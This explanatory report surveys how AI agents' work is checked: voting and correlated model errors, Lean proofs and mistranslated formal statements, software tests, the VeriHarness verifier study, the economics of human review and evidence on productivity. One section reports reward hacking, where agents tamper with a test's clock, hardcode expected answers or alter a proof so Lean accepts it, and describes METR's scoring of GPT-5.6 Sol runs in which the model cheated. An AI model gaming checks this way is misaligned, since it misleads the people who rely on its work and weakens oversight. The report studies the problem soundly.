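At 13 checkers per side, LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone. It also looks ahead only when the first votes disagree, so it misses errors that those votes agree on. With 17 checkers per side, GPT-5.2's votes so often agreed on the same wrong move that LEAD would have failed almost every time. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes from 17 to 70 to make some disagreement more likely. The success rate was then 80%, but it cost about five times as much as with 16 checkers per side.

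Consistent failure also limits how much voting can help on whole tasks. Agents in METR's tests usually succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run, so a vote would mostly give the same result as a single run.

Voting also helped only slightly on the running sums that Sinha and colleagues used. They had Gemma3 12B answer each turn several times without written reasoning and took the majority answer. They chose the number of attempts so that the total text matched that of one answer with step-by-step reasoning. Voting helped less than switching to a larger model and much less than letting the model reason.

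This is partly because models without written reasoning nearly always failed when a turn contained two words to look up, so the right total was rarely the most common answer. The votes at each turn probably also shared a history that contained the same earlier mistakes. In MAKER, voting improved on gpt-4.1-mini's answers, which were already right nearly every time. The model worked through the legal moves in writing before it answered, and it had no history that could introduce errors.

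### Separate authors, shared mistakes

If one model tends to repeat the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to let different models vote. Software engineers tried this decades ago with ordinary programs. Several teams wrote the same program separately, and the computer ran all the versions and used the majority result.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent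 failures would have produced. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

Different students made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder, not because they had copied from one another. Voting among the versions could still remove errors, but anyone who assumed the errors were independent would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one public set of results, covering 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In another, covering 349 models, they matched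 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Using models from different companies removes only a little of this overlap. After allowing for accuracy and other differences, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

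Some of these shared errors are faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such extreme agreement was rare, though, and most answer keys overall were sound. Models can also easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because multiple-choice questions often include one especially tempting wrong option that people would fall for too.

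### What happens when different models vote

Shared errors can make a majority vote of many models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

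Groups can also be less varied than they look. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures, five of them from a single family. A weighted vote was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best model alone. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was usually right but related models outvoted it. Voting among checkers has a similar problem. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

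A rule of thumb shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of extra votes. If the errors of $N$ votes have an average correlation of $\rho$, the votes are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses this formula for competition mathematics. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. The paper reports an attempt to lower the correlation by giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards from the answer. It didn't help.

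The average correlation between pairs can still be misleading. Imagine three models, A, B and C, answering four questions, and suppose that models that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer:

| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But a majority vote gets one question right in group 1 and three in group 2.

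Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, recommends measuring directly how often every model fails at once. A vote can't choose an answer that no model gave, so this rate limits the accuracy of voting. A blind spot shared by all the checks limits a checking loop in the same way. Chen gave 330 difficult maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

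Multiple-choice tests can hide this problem, because with dozens of models at least one is likely to guess right. Chen found that when models could choose from a list, at least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, as most real work requires, there were ten that no model got right.

Simple votes usually fell well short of the ceiling. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

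Mixing models worked better when their accuracy was similar. In that case, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. A mixed vote might help most with steps on which one model keeps making the same mistake. In Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might correct the mistakes each makes alone, though they didn't test this.

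## Tests, proofs and separate verifiers

When a model reviews its answer or takes a vote among several of them, it uses only information it already had. A check can do better if it adds information the model lacked when it wrote the answer, such as the result of running a program or a figure from the original accounts. The strictest such check is a proof checker, which accepts no invalid step. Software tests are looser, since they catch only the errors somebody thought to test for. A separate model that reads the work is looser still, though it can check many things that no proof or test covers.

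### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics exactly enough for a computer to check. A program checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The writer can leave a gap by typing "sorry", so a finished proof must not contain that word. It also must not add axioms of its own.

On these terms, Lean's detection rate for invalid proofs is as close to 100% as any check gets. But it also rejects sound arguments that skip a step, as most published proofs do, so someone has to write out the missing details first. AI models can now do much of that work.

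On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results and came from a trial in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

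The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs or correct claims or citations. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that counts only the problems OpenAI found within days, so the true error rate could be much higher. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

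Mathematicians disagree more about who should have to check the results OpenAI published than about how many are correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that lack a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

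A strict check matters most when success is rare. Suppose a model can solve 372 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing wrong proof for each of the rest. A referee who catches 90% of wrong proofs would still let 363 through, almost as many as the right ones. For 99% of the accepted proofs to be right, the referee would have to catch 99.9% of the wrong ones. In practice, fewer wrong proofs would reach the referee, because a model can also give up on a problem, but few human referees catch 99.9% of errors.

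An earlier trial shows how hard it is to judge such proofs without Lean. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, it thought at least five of the attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

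### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is what the mathematician meant. Suppose she wants a theorem about every number above 10, and the Lean version mistakenly covers every number that is above 10 and below 5. No such number exists, so the statement is true whatever it claims about those numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Real mistakes are harder to see because they are buried in long chains of definitions. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

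A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof even when the theorem is stated correctly. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem was that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x=0$ it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the written proof would have accepted a faulty argument.

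They found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important case. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether an initially smooth solution to the equations for fluid flow can become singular. It published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

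Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the stronger lemma from the paper in her own work is relying on something that Lean never checked.

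Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical text in general, because ordinary mathematical writing contains ambiguities that a program can't always resolve. *Unit* (2026), which describes a proof checker, proposes laying out a formal proof so that each lemma and intermediate claim has a counterpart in a detailed written version. A reader can then compare the two claim by claim, although this can't prove that they match.

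Even with these gaps, a formal proof saves a lot of work. A reader who trusts Lean and needs only the result can check the statement and the definitions it uses, which may take a few pages, and skip the proof. Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the whole argument. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

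### Software tests

A proof about a program can cover every possible input, but most software has no such proof. Programmers use tests instead, which try only some inputs. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000 random tests. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 30,000. Good testers do better than random by trying the inputs most likely to cause trouble, such as an empty file or a date of February 29.

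Tests work best when somebody has already settled exactly what the program should do. One such case is porting, or rewriting a program in another programming language without changing what it does. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, his program for running JavaScript, to Rust. A test that gives Bun some JavaScript and checks the result works the same way whatever language Bun is written in, so the old tests can check the new version. If the two versions disagree, a programmer can run both and see which is right.

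Rust adds a stricter check. Its compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects code that could misuse the computer's memory in certain ways, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. An agent porting a program to Rust can therefore correct each part until the compiler accepts it, then run the tests and fix the failures. The errors most likely to survive are in behaviour the old tests never covered, such as what happens when two rare events coincide.

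Most programming work has no old version to copy, and the tests are often less suitable. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, not counting any faults in the problems it didn't audit. This can happen when a test is written for one particular fix and, for example, requires a function name that isn't in the bug report.

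False alarms of this kind do more harm than random ones. If a checker rejects good work at random, another attempt will probably pass. But a test that requires a name the task description never mentioned will reject every correct solution that uses a different one, however often the agent tries. An agent that keeps changing its code to pass the test may also break a correct solution.

Tests also let bad work through. In a follow-up to its time horizon study, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Many solutions that passed the tests still fell short. A test can show that a function returns the right number, but it can't easily show that another programmer could understand the code or that the agent did everything the person wanted. Published success rates on automatically scored tasks therefore overstate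 how much of the work an employer could use without changes.

### When judging is easier than producing

Much office work has no tests, so in practice a person or another model has to check it. A separate verifier model can be useful even if it is no more capable than the model that did the work, because judging an answer can be much easier than producing it, as with a finished Sudoku grid.

Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the verifier must determine whether something is missing or whether a better answer exists. A driver can check that a route takes three hours by adding up the times for each stretch of road, but to check that no faster route exists, she has to consider the alternatives, which is the original problem. Similarly, a verifier can check a figure in a contract summary by finding it in the contract, but it has to read the whole contract to notice that the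 summary left out an important clause.

A verifier also needs different information or a different approach from the producer's, because models tend to share errors. A verifier that has only the finished report may judge it by whether it sounds right, and the producer wrote it to sound right. The verifier is more likely to catch errors if it can open the files the report came from.

### VeriHarness

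*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a verifier gains from access to evidence. The same model produced and checked the work, so any improvement had to come from the way it checked. The model first made ten separate attempts at a task. The verifier then had to choose the best attempt and, in the full version, improve it, without seeing the right answers or the marking scheme.

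The verifier's workspace contained the original files and the output and log of every attempt. It could read documents, redo calculations and run code. It also had a library of "skills", short notes that each describe a common mistake and how to look for it. For example, one note is a reminder to check that a growth rate covers the years in its label.

The checking happened in three stages, each in a fresh session so that one line of thought didn't crowd out another:

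- A "disagreement resolver" looked for claims on which the attempts differed and searched the files for evidence to decide between them.
- A "consensus challenger" took claims on which all the attempts agreed and tried to show that they were wrong. It also looked for requirements that every attempt had missed.
- A final session weighed the evidence from both, chose an attempt and listed the changes to make.

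Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million dollars, from the final report. The resolver identifies from the version history that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger finds that the company reports in euros, which all three attempts missed. A majority vote would have returned 100 million dollars, with both the amount and the currency incorrect.

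They ran VeriHarness on five benchmarks. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, law and consulting, and SpreadsheetBench 2 has business spreadsheets. JobBench covers 35 white-collar occupations, while Workspace-Bench Lite and WorkBuddy Bench involve work with many files, office documents and code. These are the average scores over all five:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
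| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Verifier with the files and tools only | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts every time | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Voting hardly helped. About half of the improvement from choosing among attempts came from giving the verifier access to the files, and the rest came from the set procedure and the skills. The full version beat a single attempt on every benchmark with both models, by as much as 11.7 points for Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents.

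The gains also depended on the software around the model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus did no better on JobBench than it did with a single attempt.

The study produced about 26,000 attempts for a little over $100,000, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost about $40 before any checking. That is cheap for a legal memo that would take a lawyer a day, but a score of 56 still leaves the lawyer a lot to correct.

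### When every attempt agrees

On APEX-Agents, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time, and voting cannot catch these errors. When the attempts disagreed, the most common answer was right only 47% of the time, but at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, so a verifier often has a right answer to find.

These percentages cover only the points that the benchmark's marking scheme could grade, which are probably harder than the average line in a report. Even so, about a third of the graded values on which ten attempts agreed were wrong.

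VeriHarness was also much better at choosing between different answers than at finding errors that all the attempts shared. In the 262 APEX-Agents tasks where the attempts differed, choosing with VeriHarness raised the score by 6.1 points over the average attempt. In the 154 tasks where they agreed, it added only 0.6 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because when all ten attempts give the same answer, only a revision can change it.

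The challenger did little harm, as it never rejected a claim that every attempt had got right. But in about 70% of the shared errors it failed to correct, it had checked an intermediate result that was right, and the mistake was in a later step.

With practice, the verifier learned better places to look for errors. Zhang and colleagues let the model study graded failures on practice tasks and write its own skills. On new tasks, the skill library it built from scratch beat the one people had written. Adding the model's skills to the human library worked best, scoring 6.8 points higher on APEX-Agents and 3.7 points higher on SpreadsheetBench 2 than the human library alone. On both benchmarks, the model learned not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the other attempts. Learning this way requires graded work, so a firm would have to pay for some expert grading before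 it could benefit.

### The ceiling on trying again

The last row of the VeriHarness table shows how much good work a verifier can miss. Ten attempts by Gemini 3.5 Flash usually included a better one than the verifier chose. Always choosing the best attempt would have added 15.5 points to the score of a single attempt, while VeriHarness added 4.4. Stroebl and colleagues argue that when the test is imperfect, no number of further attempts can make up the difference.

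As the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches a ceiling set by how often the model solves each problem and how many wrong answers the test lets through.

Suppose a model gets half its problems right 80% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. The test accepts every correct program and lets through 10% of wrong ones. The agent hands over the first program that passes and gives up if it runs out of attempts:

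| Attempts allowed | Right program handed over | Wrong program handed over | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 6% | 52% |
| 3 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| 10 | 62% | 27% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 66% | 34% | 0% |

Increasing the number of attempts from one to three adds more right programs than wrong ones. Increasing it from ten to unlimited adds about four right programs and seven wrong ones per hundred problems, so a firm that loses as much from a wrong program as it gains from a right one should stop earlier.

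A better test raises the maximum accuracy. If the test accepted only 1% of wrong programs, the same model could reach 92% with enough attempts. With a perfect checker such as Lean and a correct formal statement, the only limit is problems that the model never solves.

Later research on agents mostly supports this argument. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in which additional attempts stopped helping because nothing could reliably identify the good ones. Their own results suggest a partial solution. Revising an attempt with evidence from the files can produce an answer that was in none of the ten attempts, so the result can be better than the best of them. Revision raised Opus's score from 53.7 to 56.1. Another method, which combined the ten attempts into a new answer without checking the evidence, scored only 52.3.

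But evidence helps only if the files contain the answer. A verifier can look up last year's revenue, but it can't check a forecast of next year's revenue that way.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The wrong answers described so far passed checks by accident. An agent can also find a way to pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make a slow program pass a speed test might change the clock used by the test. An agent asked to fix a function might store the tests' expected answers in the code and return those.

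Repeated attempts make an agent more likely to succeed in cheating a test. If it can't solve the problem honestly, its honest attempts keep failing, and the loop ends the first time it cheats successfully. Passing then shows only that the agent found something that satisfies the test. Developers can run into the same problem when they train a model by rewarding it for passing tests.

Strict checks can have this weakness too. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI system asked to translate a proof into Lean could change its meaning so that Lean accepts it. The derivation would be valid but might prove something easier. To guard against this, someone other than the AI system can set the formal statement in advance. Similarly, software developers can keep some tests where the agent can't see or change them.

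When METR measures time horizons, it uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag runs that may contain reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

METR's 2026 estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, so the two longer estimates are very rough.

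The shortest of the three figures, 11.3 hours, would put the model slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, and the longest would put it far above. For an employer who wants the work done, a run in which the model cheats is a failure, so the shortest figure is the most useful. But an employer who checks only whether the tests pass would count those runs as successes and discover the cheating later.

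## Human review as the last check, and what deployment shows

People review much of what AI systems produce before anyone relies on it. An editor reads the draft, or a programmer reads the code and decides whether to accept it. A human reviewer has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate like any other checker, but her time is expensive and limited.

### When reviewed work pays

Suppose a job costs $H$ to do by hand. An agent's attempt costs $c$ and a review costs $v$. If the attempt is wrong, someone redoes the work at a cost of $R$. For a reviewer who makes no mistakes, AI work is cheaper than hand work when

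$$c+v+(1-p)R<H$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. If redoing the work means doing the whole job by hand, $R$ equals $H$ and the condition becomes $p>(c+v)/H$. These are the results for a job that costs $100 by hand and $1 to run:

| Cost of a review | Required success rate | Average cost at 50% success | Average cost at 90% success | Average cost at 100% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6% | $56 | $16 | $6 |
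| $20 | 21% | $71 | $31 | $21 |
| $50 | 51% | $101 | $61 | $51 |
| $80 | 81% | $131 | $91 | $81 |

An agent that fails half the time saves $29 per job if a review costs $20. Without a reviewer, the same agent could be disastrous, because the success rate needed to break even then depends on how much damage a failure does. With review, the break-even rate is the same whether rejected work goes back to the agent or to a person, provided that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

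Review also limits how much a better agent can save. If an agent costs $1 per job to run and its work costs $20 to check, each job costs $21 even if the agent never makes a mistake. Making the agent cheaper to run saves little compared with the cost of review. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, found a median cost of $2.71 per 100 lines of finished code when users left the coding to the agent, and $0.92 when the two worked together. The difference of $1.79 would pay for about one minute of a programmer's time at $100 an hour.

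The condition changes if the reviewer misses errors. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, a review costs $20, and the reviewer misses one wrong result in five. If each missed error costs $5,000, the average cost rises to $129, compared with $100 for hand work before counting human mistakes. If the person doing the job by hand makes an equally costly mistake 1% of the time, hand work costs $150 on average, while reviewed AI work costs $133, including that person's mistakes when redoing rejected jobs. If the person makes a mistake only once in 200 jobs, hand work costs $125 and is the better choice.

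### Faster writing, same reviewers

A hypothetical team of ten programmers works 400 hours a week in total. Each change to their program takes one programmer 8 hours to write and another 2 hours to review. The team finishes 40 changes a week, with 320 hours going to writing and 80 to review.

Then AI makes the writing three times as fast. The same 320 hours produce 120 changes, which need 240 hours of review, but the team has set aside only 80. If nobody changes the schedule, the team still finishes 40 reviewed changes a week, and another 80 join a queue. It can do better by moving people from writing to reviewing:

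| Writing speed | Hours per change, writing and review | Reviewed changes per week | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 + 2 | 40 | none |
| 3 times as fast | 2.7 + 2 | 86 | 2.1 times |
| 10 times as fast | 0.8 + 2 | 143 | 3.6 times |
| Instant | 0 + 2 | 200 | 5 times |

Even with a perfect agent that writes instantly, the gain can't exceed fivefold, because every change still takes 2 hours to review. An unreliable agent lowers that limit, because rejected changes take review time too. If only half its changes are right, each accepted change takes 4 hours of review on average, and the limit falls to 2.5 times. To gain more than fivefold, the team must review faster or let some changes through unreviewed.

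In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told several hundred engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

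The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company increasingly relied on AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

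The total had tripled, so by these shares the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read those closely and found nothing wrong. But if careful reading usually leads to some comments, reviewers did about as much careful reading as before, though there was far more code to review.

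### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Thinner review didn't cause a visible collapse in quality at this company. Engineers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, because these measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

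The results also don't give the reviewers' detection rate. Few changes needed undoing, perhaps because the AI reviewers caught the errors, because the code contained few of them, or because nobody had found them yet. A firm could measure the detection rate by slipping known errors into the work, as airports add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, because people find rare things harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In 10,000 images, that would be 350 missed tools in the first case and 30 in the second, so making the tools 50 times rarer cut the misses only about twelvefold. Reading a contract is very different from searching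 a picture, so these rates may not apply to reviewing AI work, but a reviewer who has approved 99 good contracts may well read the next one less carefully.

A firm also has a financial reason to review less as errors become rare. If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, finding one error costs $250 when the agent is right 90% of the time, $2,500 at 99%, and $25,000 at 99.9%. If a typical error does $1,000 of damage, the firm should review the 90% agent's work and leave most of the 99% agent's work unreviewed. A fall in human review can therefore be a sensible response to better AI, or a sign that reviewers can't keep up. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load on reviewers doubled, which suggests that at least part of the fall happened because they couldn't keep up.

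Some reviewers doubt their own ability to judge AI work. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students after a course assignment in which agents wrote the code. While 61% believed they could write instructions that led an agent to the right result, only 36% believed they could tell whether its code was correct. These figures measure confidence rather than how often students detect errors, and students have less experience than professional reviewers. But a reviewer who can't tell whether code is correct adds little protection, even with unlimited time.

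### From code to finished software

Writing code faster helps customers only if it leads to software they can use. At the company with the doubling target, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase reflects everything that changed at the company, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with developers whose AI use hadn't changed as a control. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

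Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from lines of code to published software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what happened over the next 30 weeks. These are the increases for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and for interactive agents, which write code while she watches:

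| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% |

Adopting both kinds of tool raises commits by about 140% and releases by about 30%. Agents that work alone bring the increase in commits to 180%, but they can't publish releases themselves, so the 30% excludes any contribution from them.

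Some of the apparent gains from AI may arise because developers try new tools when they are already busy. To check this, Demirer, Musolff and Yang applied the same method to two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

To explain why the gains shrink, they modelled each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and new human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. If output at one stage grows by a factor $A$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, then with the values that best fit the autocomplete data, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

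$$\left(0.75A^{-3}+0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

In the model, tripling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by only 53%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by only 59%. Interactive agents did better than the model predicts at the middle stages, probably because they also help with commits and pull requests. The model has only two adjustable numbers and treats every stage alike, so the researchers regard the result as suggestive.

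Counting lines of code also exaggerates the useful work agents do. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* analysed, only 59.4% of the code agents wrote was still there in the versions users saved. Either the agent rewrote the rest or the user discarded it.

Even releasing software doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits from it. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may not have had time to find and use them.

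### What firms report

The management consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were using agents beyond the trial stage, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before.

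The agents may still have achieved something. Most of the growth in agents was at large organisations, while the 37% covers organisations of all sizes. A yes-or-no question also can't show whether a benefit grew, although the share who both credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant was also flat, at about 6%. 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, though people may misjudge this.

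In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in October, by OpenAI's own figures, its agents still failed at about two-thirds of the research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so someone had to check the results.

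Firms may be becoming less willing to let agents work without review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), an article on the news site VentureBeat, reports on a survey of firms' plans for agents that change live systems. Among respondents whose firms used autonomous agents, 75% said in July 2026 that their firm already allowed some changes after automated tests alone, or was working towards this within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

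The August survey had only 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms that used autonomous agents. A random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but these respondents were self-selected readers and panel members, and a different group answered each month. A larger share of the August group had the final say on buying AI, but support among people with that authority also fell sharply, from 88% to 61%, so this difference doesn't explain the drop. Still, two surveys a month apart are weak evidence of a lasting change.

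In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose firms test AI before release said that a system had passed its tests and then failed in front of a customer at least once in the past year. This shows that tests miss errors, but not how often, and such failures may be rare. A firm that makes 100 releases a year, each with a 1% chance of causing such a failure, has a 63% chance of at least one.

### Other reasons for slow effects

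AI has changed finished output and earnings less than it has changed the speed of writing code, and unreliability is only one possible reason. None of these studies varied an agent's reliability while keeping the tasks and people the same, so none can measure how much of the gap unreliability causes. OpenAI's success rates come closest to measuring reliability, but they don't show what the failures cost or how much more the company would produce without them.

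In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's model, a more reliable agent needs less human review per unit of work. But the human effort in the later stages also includes design decisions and coordination, which even a perfect agent might not remove. The gains shrink with autocomplete too, where a developer accepts or rejects each suggestion as she types, so the pattern doesn't depend on agents making unsupervised mistakes. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer attributes the shrinking gains to several causes, including work processes designed before AI and technical tasks that people must finish because AI does them badly.

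Organisations also need time to change how they work. He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, but had nearly doubled after nine months. They compare this with computers, which raised productivity from the 1970s to the 1990s only where firms also reorganised work and taught new skills. McKinsey's few high performers were more likely to redesign their work around AI, though successful firms may find this easier to afford.

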